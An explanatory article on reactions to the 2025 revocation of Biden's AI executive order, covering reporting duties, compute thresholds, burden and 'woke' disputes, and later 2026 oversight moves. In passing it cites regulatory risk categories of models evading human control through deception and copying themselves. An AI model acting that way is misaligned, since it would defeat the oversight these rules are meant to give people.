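# Reactions to Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order (Executive Order 14110)

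## What did the revoked order require, and how much of it was left to revoke?

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. The order was the centerpiece of the Biden administration's AI policy. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, from writing guidelines for safety tests to easing visas for AI researchers. It also led to one direct duty for private developers, who had to tell the government about the most powerful models they were training and share those models' safety test results.

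AI companies, investors, safety researchers, civil rights groups, legislators and foreign governments disagreed mainly about whether the order was burdensome or "woke" (a critics' label for AI built to reflect left-wing views), and about whether revoking it removed safety oversight. Both disputes depend on what the order required and how much of it was still operating when Trump revoked it.

### What an executive order can do

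An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the departments and agencies under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide written for Congress, that presidents still have this power, but that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated to him.

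A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another one, without waiting for Congress or for an agency's rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule that federal contractors must tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the rule in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

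Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instruction but does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. Much of the early argument about the Biden order was about this difference.

### The tasks for agencies

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The number of tasks it contains depends on how finely they are divided. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the number at over 100, while MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported nearly 150 actions for 50 federal bodies.

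Most of the requirements were for studies, guidance and standards, with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether a model's output could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The White House science office had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund biology research then had to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it. Other sections dealt with labels for AI-generated content and with models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download.

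The order also applied to the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, issued two memoranda in 2024 to implement this part. M-24-10 required agencies to identify uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety and apply minimum safeguards to them. M-24-18 covered the purchase of AI systems.

### The duty on developers

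Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report on:

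- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers found.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from any person to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used that power to send companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, according to the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register that September. The companies' answers were confidential.

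Section 4.2(a) did not require a license or let the government block a model. It required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention release, though news reports often described it as a duty to hand over test results before release, as Shepardson (2025) did for Reuters in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*. Because the section covered planned training, the government would normally have heard of a model well before the public did, but a company could publish without waiting for an answer.

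### The compute threshold

Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order's reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report them, whether or not they trained a model. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

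Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word-pieces it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the error takes about four more.

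Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold of 10^26. Doubling the text to 30 trillion tokens raises the estimate to 1.8 × 10^26, so the developer would have had to report. A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The order used compute as a stand-in for capability because a company can calculate it in advance.

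In September 2024 the bureau wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds for models and clusters. In the same notice, it proposed making the survey a permanent rule. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that this would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

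### The two orders of January 2025

Trump's revocation order, Executive Order 14148, is the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It lists 78 items, lettered (a) to (zzz), of which 67 are executive orders and 11 are presidential memoranda. Published counts of what it cancelled range from "more than 60", which is correct for the executive orders alone, to 78. The law firm Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* uses the phrase "70 other EOs", which matches neither total. Trump used the figure of 78 in a follow-up order in March 2025, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

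The revocation order lists the Biden order as item (ggg) of 78. Its opening section attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". The revocation order mentions artificial intelligence only in the Biden order's title and gives no reason specific to AI for revoking it. It also directed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the 78 items and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

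Trump gave his reasons three days later, on January 23, in Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda. It also ordered an immediate review of all actions taken under the Biden order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The opening section states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but the operative sections only start a process for doing so.

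Several of Biden's AI measures remained in force after that week. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, lists two orders from January 2025: Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for AI data centers, and Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, including AI research. Asked about the data center order on January 21, Trump said he would not rescind it and that it sounded like "something that I would like", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*.

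The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, also remained. So did a Biden rule of January 15, 2025 restricting exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Commerce announced on May 13 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

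### "The executive order's work is completed"

An early reaction among policy specialists was that Trump had cancelled an order whose work was largely finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told reporters that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". She said the reports existed and that companies, agencies and states could build on them.

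Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the finished items would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace them. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, was more guarded. In a statement on the day of the revocation, published in MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, he said the effect on agencies would depend on what Trump told them to do next.

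Givens and Gastfriend, along with Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, also said the order resembled Trump's earlier policy. Kerry saw the order's "broad strokes" in Trump's first-term orders. Givens told MeriTalk that the agencies' work was "largely in line with the priorities" of Trump's first term. Gastfriend said Trump's first AI order came four years earlier, but it dates from February 2019. His timing fits Trump's second AI order, from December 2020.

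All four responded to the revocation order before the January 23 order put the surviving work under review. Their responses were also partly advocacy, since people who wanted the guidance to survive had good reason to present it as finished, useful and partly Trump's own.

Revocation could not undo the studies and reports that agencies had already published. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced on the order's first anniversary that agencies had completed every action due by then, "more than one hundred in all". That was the Biden administration's own account, but auditors had checked a small part of it. The GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had fully implemented them all.

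"Completed" describes the OMB memoranda less well, because agencies still had to follow them after OMB finished writing them in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, written the day after the January 23 order, said that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" and that any real change in how agencies used AI would come from revising these memoranda. Both remained in effect for a little over two months after the revocation, until OMB replaced them in April 2025 under the January 23 order.

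Developers' duty to report was a continuing obligation that ended on January 20, so the "little left" view is wrong on this point. MacKenzie acknowledged this in the same release that carried Gastfriend's calm statement. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, written the next day for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) focused on the loss of reporting and testing and did not treat the order as already carried out.

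Even so, the reporting requirement was only partly in place when Trump took office. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal, and the only data collection that the bureau described in its September 2024 notice was the survey of that January. Another unfinished rule would have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented computing power for AI development, as Dorsey & Whitney's *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024) describes. The IAPP reported that the revocation halted the proposed rules and the submission of test results. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so Trump could still demand the reports even though he had revoked the instruction to collect them.

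The argument from Trump's first term has a similar gap, because neither of his AI orders, as GAO and Wiley describe them, made private developers report their training plans or safety tests, the one duty that the revocation ended outright. His 2019 order promoted AI research, and his 2020 order set principles for trustworthy AI in government. Both were clear forerunners of the Biden order's work on standards and government use, and GAO still listed requirements from both as current for agencies in July 2025. The cloud proposal also had a precedent in Trump's order of January 19, 2021, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

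## Was the order a burden on AI companies, and was it "woke"?

Both charges are older than the revocation. Defense One (2024) reported in July 2024 that the Republican platform promised to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. White House officials repeated the first charge in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet for the order Trump signed on January 23, 2025. They wrote that Biden had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control", but they did not name any burdensome requirement. They also credited the January 23 order with revoking Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked three days earlier. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) of the Associated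 Press pointed out that the January 23 order does not identify the offending policies either.

The details of the burden charge therefore have to come from critics outside the government, who had several different complaints.

### The case that the order was a burden

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, objected to the compute threshold. Axios reported on January 21, 2025 that the firm wanted rules about harmful uses of AI and thought a threshold on development would make it hard for small companies to compete with large platforms. Six days later, Perault (2025) gave the full reasoning in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* on the firm's website. He discussed laws that states and Congress might pass and did not mention the Biden order.

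Perault compares AI with how the law treats other tools. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker but does not regulate how hammers are made. Congress likewise did not regulate the protocols that carry internet traffic, and people who used them to break the law were still liable. He argues that rules on development hurt small firms most, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup cannot. He also argues that such rules would not protect consumers, since fraud and civil rights violations are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. He suggests helping prosecutors enforce those laws, for instance with technical training.

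In another article, a16z argues that a limit based on computing power or training cost does not reliably separate small developers from large ones, because small teams in this industry build costly models. This is an answer to the view that a threshold as high as 10^26 operations leaves startups alone. The firm prefers a limit based on revenue.

The hammer comparison is weakest for the dangers that the Biden order's reporting requirement addressed. Prosecuting someone after a biological attack does not undo the attack, and officials cannot prepare for an AI capability they do not know about.

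Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, objected in summer 2024 to "the idea that we're going to deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead, according to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On a podcast that July, he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and Andreessen said the Biden administration was about to create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of big companies. The order required owners of large computing clusters only to report them, but Fortune (2024) described the two men as alarmed that it would regulate who could operate supercomputers.

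Andreessen had been much milder a few months earlier. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, published that March in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he said the best thing about the order was that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI". He called its direct commands "quite benign" but complained that it had encouraged some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways, which he expected to cause a long period of confusion.

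By July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) were writing in *The Little Tech Agenda* that regulators had permission to investigate, prosecute and threaten AI companies as they had blockchain companies. The text of the order had not changed, but the founders had other grievances by then. On the podcast, Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw".

China did catch up while the order was in force, but the timing alone does not show that the order was to blame. The Washington Times (2025) noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model on the day of the revocation that it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, also thought Chinese models had closed a gap of more than a year since 2023. In a letter to Trump dated January 21, 2025, published by Scale AI, he blamed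 government spending and did not mention the reporting duty. By his figures, China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use, and the US government put roughly 90% of its AI investment into algorithms while neglecting data and computing power.

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, focused on the order's legal basis. Two weeks after Biden signed it, the group's foundation requested government records on the use of the Defense Production Act. *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (Americans for Prosperity, 2023) calls AI "a reality, not an emergency". The foundation argued that any rules should come from Congress, and that Biden was claiming a new power to demand reports from companies without government contracts. It sued for the records after more than two months without an answer, according to Americans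 for Prosperity (2024). When Trump revoked the order, the group praised him for "preserving the proper limits of presidential emergency powers". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had likewise told Congress in March 2024 that the order went "well beyond statutory limits".

The word "emergency" is misleading here, because the Commerce Department relied on the Act's power to collect information, and the passages it quoted in the Federal Register do not require a war or a declared emergency. It is less clear whether safety tests of a general-purpose chatbot belong in a study of the industrial base. The department argued that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models, so the government needs to know which models are reliable. The foundation's lawsuit asked only for documents, so it could not settle the question. In any case, the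 objection is to how Biden imposed the duty, and the duty could be unlawful without being a heavy burden on companies.

In the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, said the order inhibited experimentation and created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules. The proposed reporting rule partly supports his complaint about vagueness. Its definition of a dual-use model included systems that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, and the government could ask companies about topics beyond those listed. But the compute threshold was a number that a company could check in advance.

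Hammond thought it premature to regulate AI as a category, but he called "basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" essential for national security. The reporting duty provided something close to that.

### What reporting would have cost

The best available measure of the burden is the Commerce Department's estimate that its proposed quarterly reports would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, about what two and a half full-time employees work. If 15 companies had to report, the top of the department's range, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. If only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours. The department gave no separate estimate in dollars, but even at $200 an hour, the reports would cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

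Some details of the proposal would have been a nuisance. A company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop. But companies that had already answered the January 2024 survey would only have had to report what had changed.

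The figures do not support the claim that the duty fell on startups. The department described every company above the thresholds as a "well-resourced" technology company and certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz's argument is stronger as a forecast, because the department expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced. But the department was also supposed to update the thresholds, which might have kept the number down.

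This was an agency's estimate of its own rule, and agencies have a reason to keep such numbers low. It also covers only the time spent on reporting, not the risk of a leak. The department acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

None of the critics discussed here named a model, product or research project that the order had stopped, and no company appears to have documented one. In its response to the January 23 order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wrote that there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had stifled the spread of AI (EPIC, 2025). The lack of examples weakens the claim that the order burdened companies but does not refute it. The quarterly rule never took effect, and an investor who avoided a project for fear of future rules would leave no public record.

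### What AI companies said

Press accounts conflict on the industry's position. The Washington Examiner wrote that the tech industry "always opposed" Biden's attempts to control it. According to The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025), the large companies building advanced models supported the order, while smaller entrepreneurs, many of whom backed Trump, opposed it.

Reactions from October 2023 fit The Star's account better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote then that the order had "some great parts" and that it would be important not to slow down smaller companies (TechCrunch, 2024). The SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, was "pleased with much of" it. Large companies had less to fear from a reporting requirement than small ones, as Andreessen Horowitz would also have predicted.

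(The Star called the order "largely voluntary", and TechCrunch described its contents as voluntary commitments. Neither description fits the survey, which was mandatory.)

Wang welcomed the new administration but did not condemn the order. In Washington during inauguration week, he told the Associated Press that the order was too long but declined to say what in it was harmful, and he said there were parts "that we strongly agree with". In his letter he favored rules for particular sectors and uses, as Andreessen Horowitz did, but he also wanted frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) tested for unforeseen risks. He asked Trump to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the standards for these tests, as Biden had. He also asked that agencies work out where existing AI regulations applied and where they might need new ones.

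The Business Software Alliance did not attack the Biden order either. After the revocation, its senior vice president Aaron Cooper said Trump should emphasize a national research strategy and build an AI workforce, according to Axios. Two days later he applauded the January 23 order in a BSA statement (2025). The burden he described was a "myriad of regulations and proposals" from different agencies and all 50 states, and revoking the Biden order did not change the state ones. He asked for clear, consistent national rules.

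The largest developers said very little about the revocation. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have commented publicly that week. The companies may have cared little about a duty they could easily meet, or they may have preferred not to criticize a new president. OpenAI had a particular reason not to criticize him, since on January 21 Trump was promoting Stargate, its joint venture to invest up to $500 billion in data centers.

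Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about AI policy that month, but not about the revocation. GeekWire reported that he warned against "heavy-handed regulations" in a post on the first day of the new Congress. At the Davos meeting, as Trump's second term began, he praised Trump's 2019 order on AI research, according to GZERO Media's *Trump's early action on AI*.

Smith and Andreessen Horowitz both later asked for some federal role. The nine aims in Andreessen Horowitz's agenda for federal legislation included a "national standard for AI model transparency" and punishment for harmful uses. In July 2026, Smith told Fortune (2026) that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs" and should be involved enough to do what was necessary without being heavy-handed.

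### The "woke" charge

The platform did not explain which "Radical Leftwing ideas" it meant. The Associated Press linked the phrase to complaints about "woke AI" from Elon Musk and other Trump allies. Daniel Cochrane, a technology policy associate at the conservative Heritage Foundation, offered an argument for the platform's claim in the Washington Examiner on January 30, 2025.

Cochrane said the order in practice gave agencies closed-door access to the most powerful models, so officials could press developers to make "fixes" before release without the public ever learning what had changed. He called this "a blatant attempt to encode censorship into AI from the start". He cited Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced racially diverse versions of historical figures, including black Nazis. In his view, large companies had given up accuracy for political goals such as "appeasing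 the Biden administration".

James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity had made a similar argument in 2024. He compared the order with the dispute in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about officials who urged social media companies to take down posts. He wrote that the public at least saw social media posts before companies took them down, whereas pressure on an AI developer could keep content from ever appearing.

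The mechanism is possible, since a company that has to describe its tests to the government may well try to please it. The Associated Press noted that little was publicly known about how these confidential exchanges worked. The proposed reporting rule also gives Cochrane's argument some support. It defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies had to report the results of relevant red-team tests. A developer that had tested its model for racial bias might therefore have had to tell the government what it found.

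But the dangers the Commerce Department singled out for red-team reports were biological weapons, software attacks, tools to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. The reporting duty required companies to share information about a model, but not to give officials access to it. The AI Safety Institute got access to some developers' models through voluntary agreements. Section 4.2(a) also gave nobody the power to order a fix, and Cochrane cited no case in which an official had asked for one. Gemini shows that a company can overcorrect for bias, but he offered no evidence that Google did so because of the order.

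The Associated Press concluded that the order "didn't restrict free speech". Its content provisions called for standards for watermarking AI-generated material, to protect against impersonation and sexual deepfakes. But the order did have explicit civil rights aims. It warned that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" and caused new kinds of discrimination, and it directed several agencies to guard against such harms. Someone who regards these aims as left-wing ideology can fairly say that the order promoted them, but that is different from saying that it dictated what chatbots say.

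### The civil rights groups' reply

Civil rights groups wanted to keep the order because of these provisions. They were concerned about algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse without justification because of race, sex, disability or a similar trait. Defense One reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on safeguards for agencies' use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a final rule applying health programs' nondiscrimination requirements to AI.

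The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, criticized the revocation in a statement on January 21, 2025. Most of the statement is about Trump's pardons, immigration and diversity programs, but in one paragraph the coalition called the Biden order "a necessary step" against discriminatory systems and its revocation "an incredible mistake". It warned that without safeguards on federal AI, people could unfairly lose access to housing, health care and financial aid. It said, for example, that UnitedHealthcare had denied care to a patient, Gene Lokken, because of an algorithm. But the order's safeguards on the use of AI mostly applied to federal agencies, not to private insurers.

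Accountable Tech (2025), a group that campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, responded to the revocation by listing protections against AI fraud, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and unsafe tools in health care, and said "these protections disappear". This was an overstatement. The memoranda on government AI were still in force, the health rule was a regulation that a president cannot cancel by revoking an order, and civil rights statutes applied to AI before Biden signed the order. The group also said that developers would no longer have to test their models for security threats, but the Commerce Department's rule would only have required them to report the results of their tests, not to run any.

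Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation partly disagreed with both sides. He told the Washington Examiner that AI discrimination rarely comes from bad intent and mostly from the historical data that models learn from. He said companies already have a strong incentive to fix it because a discriminatory product embarrasses them, but that federal standards could help them do so "more effectively for less money". Neither the burden charge nor the "woke" charge allows for such savings.

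The argument over the word "woke" continued after the revocation. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at "woke AI" in the language models the government buys. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference replied the same day that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works.

### What the budget office kept and dropped

The January 23 order sent back for revision the Biden-era memoranda that required agencies to show their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office who had helped write Biden's policy, told the Associated Press that the rewrite, due within 60 days, would show "which Americans' rights and safety" the administration wanted to protect.

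OMB issued the new memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline. M-25-21, on the use of AI, kept much of the Biden system. It merged the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the people who oversee the systems, and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements still had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

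The memo dropped the explicit instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also dropped the requirements to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out of AI in favor of a human. Effects on civil rights still counted in deciding whether a use of AI was high-impact.

OMB kept most of the testing and paperwork that a critic of burdensome rules might have cut, but removed the provision closest to what critics called "woke". In its companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, OMB kept protections against dependence on a single vendor and told agencies to favor American-made AI products.

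## Did the revocation remove safety oversight of the most powerful AI models?

The revocation removed the compulsory part of federal safety oversight, which was the developers' duty to report to the government. Neither the June 2026 order nor the safety accord that Trump and six companies signed that September restored this duty. But the government's testing of frontier models had always depended on agreements with their developers, and it continued after the revocation.

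### What the critics predicted

Accountable Tech had warned that security threats would go unreported. Samuel Hammond, a critic of the Biden order, still wanted the government to keep monitoring the top AI labs.

Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, responded in a statement it issued on the day of the revocation. She called the revocation a "politically-motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" and "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires", and said it would leave the public unprotected from AI's harms. She asked whether it had been too much to want transparency about safety tests, or federal standards for cybersecurity risks.

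Her point about a replacement remained true for more than 16 months. In his January 23 order, Trump called for an action plan but did not ask developers for any safety information, and he did not sign an order on reviewing frontier models until June 2, 2026. Later events cannot settle the claim of "payback," because it concerns Trump's motives.

Before Trump signed the January 23 order, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the IAPP that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes around the world. He thought this could help attempts to weaken the EU's guidance on its AI Act. The industry had long argued that it could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, and he said the country was now "in the middle of a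 live experiment to see if this is true".

### The AI Safety Institute survives

News reports often say the Biden order created the AI Safety Institute, which would make the institute's survival after the revocation puzzling. Examples include Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Fortune, 2026) and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

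The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) instead attributes the institute's creation to the department itself. On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the department announced that it would establish the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It did so at Biden's direction, and the institute was meant to support the tasks the order had assigned to the department. So the order prompted the institute's creation but was not its legal basis, and revoking the order did not close the institute.

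However, the institute had little legal protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the institute's responsibilities are not written into law, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that safety advocates feared deep staff cuts. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts, if confirmed, would "severely impact" the government's ability to research AI safety. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had been calm about the revocation itself, said closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

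The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick announced the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's tasks changed less than this language suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

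On May 5, 2026, Axios reported that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models. It did not say how many dated from the Biden years.

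At least within the United States, companies did not shun the safety institute the way Venkatasubramanian had feared they would. More of them had agreements with it in 2026 than when he spoke. One reason may be that CAISI had promised to be the industry's main contact in government and to defend it against foreign rules.

The agreements did not fully replace the lost reporting duty. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed more than 15 months after the revocation. Until then, the government had no standing right to information from them about planned training or how they protected model weights. Any developer can also decline to sign, and Meta was not among the five companies that Axios listed.

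### Why the administration changed course in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company limited access to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the risks, according to the Associated Press report *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026).

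Anthropic restricted Mythos when no federal rule required it to, which counts against the forecast that companies would pause safety measures. The government also still learned of this particular danger after the reporting duty ended. But Anthropic was unusually willing to publicize the risks of its product, and another developer might have said less.

Mythos gave officials who had opposed safety rules a reason to want some, because a model that can break into banks and power companies is a national security problem. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow future models to be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", Goldman reported. That would have gone much further than Biden's order, which did not require approval before a release.

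Trump was due to sign an AI order on May 21, and the White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office. He called off the signing, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". The draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. This episode makes Nelson's suspicion about Silicon Valley's influence more plausible, but it happened 16 months after Trump revoked the Biden order and is not evidence of why he did so.

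Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, without a ceremony. The main known change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

### The June 2026 order beside the Biden order

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praises Trump for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration. Much of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, told agencies to design a review framework within 60 days. The section overlaps in purpose with the Biden order's reporting duty but differs on almost every practical point.

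| | Biden order's reporting duty | June 2026 order's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models? | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| What do companies share? | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| When? | Continuously, starting with planned training | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
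| With whom? | The Commerce Department | The federal government, under a framework led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Which risks? | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and others | Advanced cyber capabilities |

The order counts the 30 days from a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public gets the model, but news reports, including the Associated Press's, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

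One advantage of the newer framework is that officials who have the model can look for problems that the company has not found and so could not report. But thirty days before release, the developer has already spent the money on training and has customers waiting, whereas the Biden order covered training that was still planned.

The new threshold is also harder for companies to anticipate than the Biden order's compute threshold. Freshfields' *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that they would know little about where the NSA drew the line, although the order lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies. Critics who had called the Biden order vague could make a stronger case against this one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute made that complaint, calling the order "a step in the right direction" but telling the Associated Press that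 giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He said the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in court over a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

### Was it a return to Biden's policy?

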